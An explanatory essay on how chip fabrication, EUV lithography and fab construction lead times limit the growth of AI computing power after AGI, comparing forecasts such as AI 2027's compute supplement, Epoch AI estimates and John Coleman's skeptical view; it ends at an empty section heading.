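# Chip factory and lithography lead times as limits on computing growth after AGI

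## How AI chips are made and where the time goes

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips made in a small number of factories, which take years to plan, build and bring to full output. This delay matters for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. In some scenarios, computing power after AGI multiplies every year or faster and supports vast numbers of digital workers, each a running copy of an AI that does the work of one person. AI engineers could presumably design chips and plan factories much faster than human engineers, but the factories would still need concrete, clean air and some of the most intricate machines anyone makes. People who study the subject disagree about how much these physical requirements would slow the growth of computing power.

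### From blank wafer to data centre

Nvidia's Rubin is a useful example of an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models. Systems containing it began shipping in volume in the third quarter, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). Nvidia designs Rubin but has no fab, the industry's word for a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. ASML's *How microchips are made* lists Nvidia among the "fabless" companies, which pay a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to produce their designs. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

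A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, that holds many chips. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how wafers are processed. First, a machine deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical from suppliers such as JSR, Fujifilm and Dow. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask (a stencil of that layer's pattern) and shrinks the image onto the resist. With the usual kind of resist, the light makes the exposed areas soluble. A developer washes them away, and an etching machine uses gas or a chemical bath to cut the pattern into the film underneath. For some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts, a necessary step in making transistors. The factory then strips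 off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and starts again with the next film.

Chips take a long time to make because the process is repeated for each layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML, and each must line up with the ones below it to within nanometres. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, the head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says a wafer on a 3 nm process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. ASML counts hundreds of individual steps and Li counts thousands, presumably because they define a step differently, but their time estimates are similar. Li gives more than three months from design to production, and ASML gives up to four. Spread over 70 rounds, that is around a day and a half per round. The time a wafer takes to pass through all the steps in a fab is called its cycle time.

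After the last layer is added, the fab tests the chips and a saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. Some dies do not work, and the share that do is called the yield. A faulty die takes as many months and as much material to make as a working one.

Other fabs make the memory at the same time. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside it. The maker runs vertical electrodes through thousands of microscopic holes in each chip, according to SK hynix. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM for Rubin, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. Memory accounts for most of the wafers. Patel estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of memory.

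Advanced packaging joins processors and memory in one unit. The main process is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which entered volume production in 2012, according to TSMC's *CoWoS*. Processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that connects them. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, the transcript of a company keynote, describes this step for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. One interposer wafer carries 32 processor dies and 128 memory stacks, enough for 16 finished processors with two dies and eight stacks each. A bad stack would ruin the good chips packaged with it, so SK hynix tests each stack before packaging, according to ServeTheHome.

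The Taiwanese testing firm KYEC then runs each Blackwell processor for several hours in an oven at 125 °C. Processors that pass go to Foxconn and other manufacturers, which mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into racks of 72 processors. A finished rack has 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kg. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in Rubin's supply chain.

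This last stretch can go quickly. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 processors, and that customers had their first racks a month after the first one came off the production line. Nvidia also plans to sell containers with seven racks already fitted inside, which it expects to cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days. The 14-day figure is the seller's best case and assumes the site is already prepared.

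### Why the newest chips need EUV

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature size. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

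Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method. Its most advanced machines use light of 193 nm, with an NA of 1.35 according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Put those numbers into the formula and the floor for a single exposure is about 36 nm. The machines already print features of 38 nm, as ASML's *Light and lasers* notes, so there is almost nothing left to squeeze out. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm. Its standard machines have an NA of only 0.33, and the floor still drops to about 10 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* rates those machines at 13 nm and the newest ones, with better optics, at 8 nm. (A name like "3 nm" is a label for a generation of manufacturing, or node. It does not give the size of any particular feature.)

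A fab can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer across several masks and exposing the wafer repeatedly. Each extra exposure adds work and another chance of misalignment, and both problems grow as the patterns shrink. EUV removes some of these steps, according to the trade article *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. Mature nodes are older generations that a fab can run without EUV. The newest generations, called the leading edge, need EUV for their most intricate layers.

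Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each machine makes its light by hitting falling droplets of molten tin, about 25 microns wide, with laser pulses that turn them into glowing plasma. It does this 50,000 times a second. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on EUV research. A leading-edge fab still needs DUV machines as well, because only about 20 of the 70 or so rounds of lithography on Patel's 3 nm wafer use EUV.

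### Building a fab

All of this assumes that the fab already exists. A company that wants a new one first needs a site with permits and enough power and water. Builders then put up the shell and the heavy structure that supports it. Inside the shell, contractors fit out the cleanroom, where air circulates continuously through filters. The usual standard allows at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of air and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre, according to ASML.

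Machine installation comes next. ASML builds each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles and retests it, which by Patel's account takes many months. Once the machines work, engineers qualify the process by running wafers through the whole sequence until the chips meet their specification and pass reliability tests. In the final stage, the ramp, the fab adds machines and raises yield until it reaches full output of good chips.

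The stages overlap in practice. A company can order machines while its factory is still under construction, and has good reason to, since the machines take a long time to arrive.

### Stock, output and capacity

"Computing growth" can refer to growth in any of three quantities, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about chips. The stock of computing power is everything installed and running. Output is what the fabs make in a year. Capacity is the most they could make in a year with their existing plants and machines.

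Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Suppose also that existing fabs, running at full capacity, add 5 million H100-equivalents a year, and that nobody builds another fab.

| Year | Capacity (millions a year) | Output (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
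| 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 20% |

The stock triples in four years while capacity stays constant. But the stock's growth rate falls every year, and the table doesn't account for chips wearing out. If a chip lasts five years, the stock eventually settles at 25 million, which is five years of output. Doubling the stock every year is much harder, because output has to double every year too, and once no idle capacity remains, capacity must also double every year.

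Better chip designs loosen this limit somewhat, because they add more computing power to the stock for each wafer a fab makes. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin both have two processor dies, but the company rates Rubin at 35 petaflops for low-precision training and Blackwell at 10 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Part of that gain comes from a newer manufacturing process rather than from design. Chipmakers can also switch capacity from phone and PC chips to AI chips, but only until they have switched all of it.

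A fab's capacity depends on its machines, which also accumulate over time. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are in use and that about 70 more will arrive in 2026. Even if ASML never made more than 70 a year, the number in use would keep growing as long as new machines outnumbered retired ones. Chip output could grow with it, and the stock of chips would grow faster still, though the percentage growth of each would shrink every year.

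### Lead time and throughput

Lead time is the wait from a decision or order to a working factory, machine or supply. Throughput is how many units arrive per year once they start arriving. Lead time can change without changing throughput. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and each takes 100 days to finish, which is the fab's cycle time. It produces nothing for the first 100 days, then 1,000 wafers a day, with 100,000 in progress at any moment. If engineers cut the cycle time to 50 days, the first wafers come out 50 days sooner, but the fab still finishes 1,000 a day as long as it starts 1,000 a day.

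Suppose a fab takes four years from decision to full output, and each year companies order twice as much new capacity as the year before. The new capacity comes online four years after it is ordered, but it still doubles every year, just as it would with a one-year lead time. If orders grow as e^(gt), arrivals grow as e^(g(t − L)), so the lead time L delays growth without changing its rate, g.

Shifting the curve to the right still greatly reduces the capacity available at any given time. In this example, the capacity that arrives each year is one-sixteenth of what companies order that year. If demand surged after AGI, companies would at first receive only the capacity ordered before the surge. Nvidia's recent deals show this delay on a small scale. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reported billions of dollars in commitments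 to six suppliers of packaging, testing and other parts of the supply chain, for extra supply that arrives from 2027 through 2028.

The arithmetic assumes that orders can keep doubling, which requires the firms that make the machines to keep doubling their throughput. Throughput is separate from how long each machine takes to make. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody has to wait for one generation of fabs before starting the next, which might not hold after AGI. If chips from today's fabs are needed to run the robots and digital workers that build the next fabs, the lead time affects the growth rate. For example, if each generation of fabs takes four years to produce a doubling in the number of fabs, capacity would grow by about 19% a year.

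## What the scenarios claim about computing growth and digital populations

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario's hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027, multiplying by about 2.25 each year.

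### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean gets the growth rate by multiplying two others:

growth in computing power (2.25) ≈ growth in chip production (1.65) × growth in chip efficiency (1.35)

Production here means the total area of silicon that goes into AI chips each year, counted in H100-sized pieces. Efficiency means computing power per unit of that area. Newer processors are bigger as well as more efficient, so only part of their added computing power comes from efficiency. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to do six times the arithmetic of an H100 with about 2.4 times the silicon, so its efficiency would be 2.5 times as high. That is growth of about 1.35 times a year over three years, which matches the historical trend.

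The production figure depends on packaging and memory. Dean expected the raw capacity of advanced packaging and HBM plants to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. Wafers for the processors looked plentiful. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, and they would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year.

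| Year | AI chip area (millions of H100-sized chips) | Output (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 60 | 100 |

Much of the forecast growth comes from giving AI a larger share of the wafers TSMC already makes. Dean put the growth of TSMC's capacity at only about 15% a year, and expected wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 times a year to around 1.25 after 2027. With efficiency still improving 1.35 times a year, computing output would grow about 1.7 times a year, which is slower than annual doubling. This slowdown would come just as the scenario's superintelligence arrives. Dean includes AI-designed chips, but they only raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The supplement doesn't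 model what a superintelligence might do to the factories.

### How the forecast has fared

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has held up pretty well so far. The best check comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company earnings, disclosures and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. The two figures use slightly different measures of processing power, and Epoch AI's is a minimum, so I wouldn't read much into the gap.

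The starting points were also close. The sales in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for the first nine months of 2024, and Dean assumed 5 million for the full year.

Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, while Dean had forecast 2.2 times. The same analysis estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Dean had forecast 3.4-fold growth for the leading AI company, expecting its share of the world's chips to rise as well. Dean seems to have picked the right bottleneck. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the supply of HBM as the limit on how many AI chips the industry can make.

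The 100 million figure for 2027 still looks reachable. If the stock tripled to 15 million during 2025, 10 million of it was added that year. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, they will be 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to just over 100 million.

### The present trend

The 2.5 figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), which tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2024. It is the baseline for judging claims of faster growth. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a surge in demand. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and might be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the fiscal quarter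 that ended in July.

Quarterly figures are uneven, so one supplier's growth in a single quarter is weak evidence of how fast the whole industry can grow. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, report that shipments of the processors Broadcom supplies for Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

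Epoch AI gives a higher growth rate alongside its quarterly table, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this is for the total stock and includes the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will approach that rate. It may already be close, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year.

Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than that. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. The index counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, because a chip running a large model spends much of its time moving data (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Newer chips have presumably improved more in memory and links than in arithmetic, so part of the 4.6-fold rise probably reflects a change of chip generation.

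A population of digital workers can therefore grow nearly twice as fast as the computing power it runs on, even before anyone makes the models cheaper to run. Demand could absorb much of that growth. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Populations on chips already made

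Most of the well-known population figures are estimates of how many copies of the first AGI could run on the chips a company would already have when it builds it, so they don't depend on new factories being built after AGI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Amodei imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, possibly as early as 2026. The copies run on the hardware that trained the model. His only substantial remark about chip supply is that the number of copies matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a hypothetical country of 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027.

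Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a higher number in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected companies to have enough chips by the time it arrived to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Soon afterwards, he thought, they could run them at ten or more times human speed. He discusses chip supply, including TSMC's capacity, packaging and HBM.

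Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a similar method in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number follows if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 per second, or about 3 × 10^21 per year. But the number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the company's chips are. If training took three years, the same chips could run only a third as many copies at once.

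Dean forecasts a smaller but faster population. The forecast's summary has the leading company running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. The detailed table gives somewhat lower figures of 600,000 copies and 430 tokens a second each. Both sets of figures rest on the software assumption that AI research will shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during the year.

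Based on current models, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers doing tasks that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, so the conversion from chips to workers is very uncertain.

Li and Bye's more recent estimate covers all the AI chips that could be built with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. With today's best models, these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Running around the clock, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. Li and Bye compare only hours worked, so these agents shouldn't be counted as digital workers, meaning AIs that can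 each replace a person.

### Growth after AGI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described much faster growth in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a scan of a human brain that runs on a computer and can do any work the original person could. Hanson expected ems within about a century. Typical ems would think about a thousand times faster than humans, their population would reach billions or even trillions, and their economy would double every month or so, perhaps faster.

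Monthly doubling means growth by a factor of 4,096 in a year. Hanson's figure is for the whole economy, but ems run on computers, so their economy probably couldn't keep up that pace unless computing hardware did too. The book discusses hardware at length, particularly energy and cooling. It supports fast growth partly by noting that factories can produce their own mass in products within months, but it doesn't work through the lead times of chip fabs or lithography machines.

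Karnofsky made a similar argument in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). Digital people could copy themselves and run at different speeds, so their numbers could grow as fast as the hardware to run them, which he thought could make economic growth explosive. He considered it possible this century. He described what would follow if the computers existed, but left open how quickly anyone could build them.

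*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, estimates from recent trends that the total cognitive labour of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from more computing power for running models, and a factor of ten comes from running them more efficiently. The growth in computing power is no faster than the present trend.

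Huawei, which sells computing hardware, expects up to 900 billion AI agents by 2035, about 100 for every person, according to PostToday's *Huawei คาด AI Agents จะมากกว่าประชากรมนุษย์ 100 เท่าในปี 2035* (2026). It also expects them to enormously increase demand for processing power. These agents are systems that can work and make decisions by themselves, a far looser standard than doing a whole person's job.

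### Five classes of claim

The claims fall into five classes, based on what they require of the hardware. The growth rates refer to physical computing power and exclude gains from better software.

| Class | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Where the claim comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two- to threefold growth a year | 7.6 to 12 months | 8 to 27 times | Dean's forecast to 2027; the trend measured by Juniewicz and You |
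| Annual doubling, sustained after AGI | 12 months | 8 times | Scenarios in which an automated economy builds its own factories |
| Tenfold growth within a year | 3.6 months | 1,000 times | A hardware reading of very fast growth in AI labour, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold |
| Doubling in weeks | About a month or less | 69 billion times or more | Hanson's em economy, if computing keeps pace |
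| Digital populations in the billions | Depends on the starting stock | Depends on the starting stock | Hanson; Huawei's forecast; Li and Bye's estimate for a cheaper model |

AI computing power already more than doubles each year, but even annual doubling would be hard to sustain. Ten years of it would take the total from 100 million H100-equivalents to about 100 billion, far more than chipmakers could reach by switching existing capacity to AI.

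Tenfold growth in a year is the growth class with the least support from these authors, because their fast growth figures are mostly for labour rather than computing hardware. It is still worth testing, since a tenfold increase in hardware would turn Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents into a billion without any improvement in software.

Most of the disagreement about digital populations in the billions is over what counts as a member. Li and Bye reach billions with chips made by the end of 2027 if each running session of a model that needs little compute counts. If each member has to do everything a skilled person can, the same chips might support far fewer, and better software or more fabs would have to make up the shortfall.

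## The view that physical steps keep chip growth slow

Some people who know the chip industry well think AGI would have little effect on how fast chip production grows. *John Coleman's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, states this view most directly. Coleman is an engineer who builds AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States. He defines AGI by speed rather than cost, as AI that can do all digital office work ten times as fast as people, and asks how its arrival tomorrow would affect chip production.

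He puts the normal growth of leading-edge capacity at 14% a year. He thinks AGI would raise this to 16.8–18.2% over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived too. Growth in the industry's total capacity would rise from 7% to 8.4–9.1%. Both ranges come from increasing the normal growth rate by 20–30%. After three years, the world would have about 8–11% more leading-edge capacity than without AGI.

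### What faster thinking would leave unchanged

Coleman starts with the companies that make chipmaking machines. ASML ships about 65 EUV machines a year, and Patel expects about 70 in 2026. Coleman's post sometimes gives the figure as 65 a quarter, but the yearly figure is correct. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine. AI could do all of ASML's design and planning, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind optics and expand their own plants. Assembling a machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab.

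The car chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 shows how slowly supply can respond even when buyers urgently need chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use it as their main historical example in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Carmakers lost production of about 11 million vehicles and an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone. Car chips made up only about a tenth of the chip market and didn't require the most advanced manufacturing processes. Yet the industry couldn't meet demand within three years, and in late 2022 some chipmaking machines had lead times of 24 to 30 months. This is good evidence that money alone doesn't produce fabs quickly. It is weaker evidence about chip growth after AGI, because chipmakers had only human engineers and builders, and they had reason to worry that the shortage would end before a new fab opened.

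Coleman's second reason comes from his own job improving yield. A leading-edge fab has historically needed one to two years of trial and error to raise its yield, and each wafer takes months to pass through. AI could find the cause of a defect much faster, but the fab has to make the defective wafers first. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Some failures only appear once the fab is running a thousand wafers a day, and sensors miss some of the signals an AI would need. He doubts that simulation could replace these trials, because nobody understands all the interactions well enough to model them.

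Suppose each round of trial and error takes three months in the fab and one month to analyze. An AI that did the analysis instantly would shorten the round from four months to three. Coleman's argument doesn't rule out that the AI could also choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds.

Other steps have their own fixed times. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults show up, and nobody can install machines until the building is finished. Coleman gives construction times of 18 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and thinks better planning would save three to six months. Concrete sets at the same rate in both places, so most of the 20-month gap must come from something other than physical limits.

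He thinks robots would add little because leading-edge fabs already process wafers automatically and mainly need people for maintenance and repair. He guesses that perfectly reliable humanoid robots would raise output by less than 1%, by reducing scrap and improving yield. Fabs would also test the robots for months before using them, since a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. The industry is short of technicians, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes about two years. AI could also improve the teaching.

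Coleman thinks useful humanoid robots are very unlikely within ten years of ordinary human research. But in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' poor "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, AGI would remove the main obstacle. The larger gap in Coleman's case is that his evidence about robots is mostly about running a fab, while robots could matter much more in building fabs and making the machines inside them.

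*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* draws on the chip industry's history. The industry has used its own improved chips for decades and has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth hasn't exploded. The essay argues that a shortage of ideas doesn't limit large-scale industry in the way it might limit basic research. It also acknowledges that AI might replace human labour far more effectively than earlier chips did.

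### Lead times that grow with scale

These physical steps matter more as orders get larger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a cloud company can provide ten AI chips in seconds, while an order for 100,000 could take months or years. For an order of about 10 million, TSMC would need new fabs, which take three to five years to build. An order for a billion would also require more engineers, power plants and factories for chipmaking tools. Much of this work could happen in parallel, but any tools needed to make other tools would have to be built first.

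Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI turned this idea into a rule of thumb in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They estimated the main constraint on an AI company at each level of total spending on computing power, then used past projects and reported delivery times to estimate how long each constraint takes to overcome.

| Main constraint | Company's spending on computing power | Lead time |
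| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

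From the top of this table to the bottom, spending rises by about four factors of ten and the lead time by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. The increases are uneven, however, and going from an upgraded fab to a new one adds two to three years. Near the end of the article, Edelman and Ho also refer to eight months for each tenfold increase, and say it could plausibly be only four months.

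They estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030. Allowing for lengthening lead times, they expect it to reach that level about five years later.

Much of the five-year delay depends on how investors behave. Edelman and Ho expect them to pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If OpenAI instead kept ordering 2.2 times as much every year without waiting, while lead times grew by a year for each tenfold rise in its computing stock, it would reach a trillion dollars about two years late, and growth would slow to about 1.8-fold a year. The delay would be close to the full five years if each 2.2-fold step had to finish before the next began and took about four months longer than the last.

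After AGI, investors would presumably worry much less about returns, because AI could do most people's jobs. The physical part of the delay would remain, but it is the smaller part. Investors are already willing to fund a lot, with AI capital spending across the industry approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

A single company can increase its computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI expects the top companies to have much less room to do this within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production, which would take dramatic economic changes to speed up.

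Edelman and Ho accept that lead times can fall. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. They also mention that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs. They still expect a slowdown, although they consider the effects of automation very speculative. (Their article appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's.)

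Slower growth in computing power before AGI could also delay AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of software tasks that AI can complete depends on computing power. In a forecast based on OpenAI's projected computing power, AI reaches 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than in a simple extrapolation of the trend.

### How many wafers AGI would need

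Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they think requires cheap robots as well as software. They estimate the probability of each of ten necessary steps, such as avoiding major wars and inventing the algorithms, and multiply them to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They put the chance of making enough chips and power plants at 46%, and of making enough chips alone at 51%.

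Nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need, so they gave equal weight to seven possibilities, from fewer than 100,000 wafers in total to more than a billion. They assumed that chips last five years and would by then be 100 times as cost-effective as an H100. Their starting point was Nvidia's production in early 2023, which they put at about 20,000 wafers a year. These are the middle and upper cases:

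| Wafers needed in total | Wafers needed a year | Growth a year over 15 years | Chance of making them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% | 90% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% | 50% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% | 5% |

The first of these cases already looks far too cautious. Dean forecast 16 million H100-sized AI chips for 2026. At the paper's 50 chips per wafer, that is about 320,000 wafers, well above what 17% growth would reach in 2038. Dean counts every company's AI chips, not just Nvidia's, but the gap is still large.

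It is also odd that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the second case only a 50% chance, because switching existing capacity to AI chips would be enough to meet it without any new fabs. They estimate that the whole world was already making two million leading-edge wafers a year in 2022, and they say that Nvidia's output could in theory grow about 100-fold if chipmakers switched capacity from phones, laptops and other products.

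The 20 million case might not need extraordinary construction either. The industry association SEMI (2025) expects world capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 1.4 million wafers a month by 2028, or nearly 17 million a year. That category is broader than the 5 nm wafers in the paper, and by 2038 a 7 nm fab might be too old to make the best AI chips. Still, most of the difficulty would be in upgrading fabs and using their output for AI, rather than in building ten times as many.

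Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't expect AGI to solve the supply problem. They think it would probably arrive late in their 20-year window, and that the first versions wouldn't immediately solve logistical problems that thousands of smart people have worked on for decades. But they say their odds include some chance that AI transforms manufacturing. Coleman's figures, which cover only the first few years, allow much less for that possibility.

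### Testing the 20–30% estimate

Coleman is 70–80% confident in his account of the existing bottlenecks, but he calls the 20–30% figure a guess based on his experience and reading. He does not calculate it from the bottlenecks. He relied heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025, for research and writing, though he reviewed every line.

If building capacity is a single chain of tasks, and AI does the office work ten times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the guess of a 20–30% speedup implies that office work originally took about 19–26% of the time. That share seems reasonable enough for a fab, but the calculation assumes that AI can't speed up the physical tasks at all.

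The 14% baseline is SEMI's forecast for capacity at 7 nm and below, which rises from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. It measures wafers, while the scenarios are about computing power. Combining SEMI's 14% with Dean's 35% yearly improvement in chip efficiency gives about 1.54-fold yearly growth in computing power, well below the 2.5-fold that Juniewicz and You measured. Much of the difference presumably comes from chipmakers giving AI a larger share of their wafers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says the industry could easily do this at first, because fabs can switch to new chip designs.

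Once AI's share of wafers can't grow any further, the 1.54-fold figure becomes the better guide. Coleman's uplift would raise it to between 1.58 and 1.60, shortening the doubling time of yearly output from about 19 months to about 18. He deliberately leaves out better chip designs and software, so any gains AGI made there would add to this growth, and he doesn't rule out very fast AI progress through better software.

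The baseline has also risen without AGI. SEMI's forecast for 2027 spending on 300 mm fab equipment has gone from $120 billion, as reported by Circuits Assembly, to more than $150 billion. Part of the increase may reflect higher prices, and much of the money goes to memory. But if new capacity rose in proportion to spending, ordinary demand would already have produced an increase about as large as the one Coleman expects from AGI.

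A bigger problem is that he asks what AGI would do over the next decade, but his estimate covers two to three years. By his own figures, new fabs take two to four years to build, so nearly all the capacity that opens in the period he estimates will come from projects already under way. Even if AGI completely changed how fast companies build fabs and machines, the effect on capacity would still be small by year three. I trust his estimate much more for those first years than for the seven that follow.

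Most of his reasons concern lead time, which delays growth without necessarily lowering its rate. Builders can pour concrete at a hundred sites at once, and engineers can apply much of what they learned about yield at the first fab to later ones. But a shortage of EUV machines would limit how many fabs could open in the same year.

Coleman lists five developments that would change his mind:

- simulations that predict yield without physical wafers
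- ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a new way to print chips that avoids EUV and that companies can scale up quickly
- past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry

The ASML test would be the easiest to observe, but its requirement that output grow about 75% a year is stricter than it needs to be. If output grew only 30% a year from 2026, ASML would fail the test, but the number of EUV machines in use would grow by roughly a quarter every year. That is faster than the 18.2% at the top of Coleman's range, although wafer capacity would grow more slowly than the number of machines if newer chips needed more rounds of EUV.

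## The view that an automated economy can outgrow the lead times

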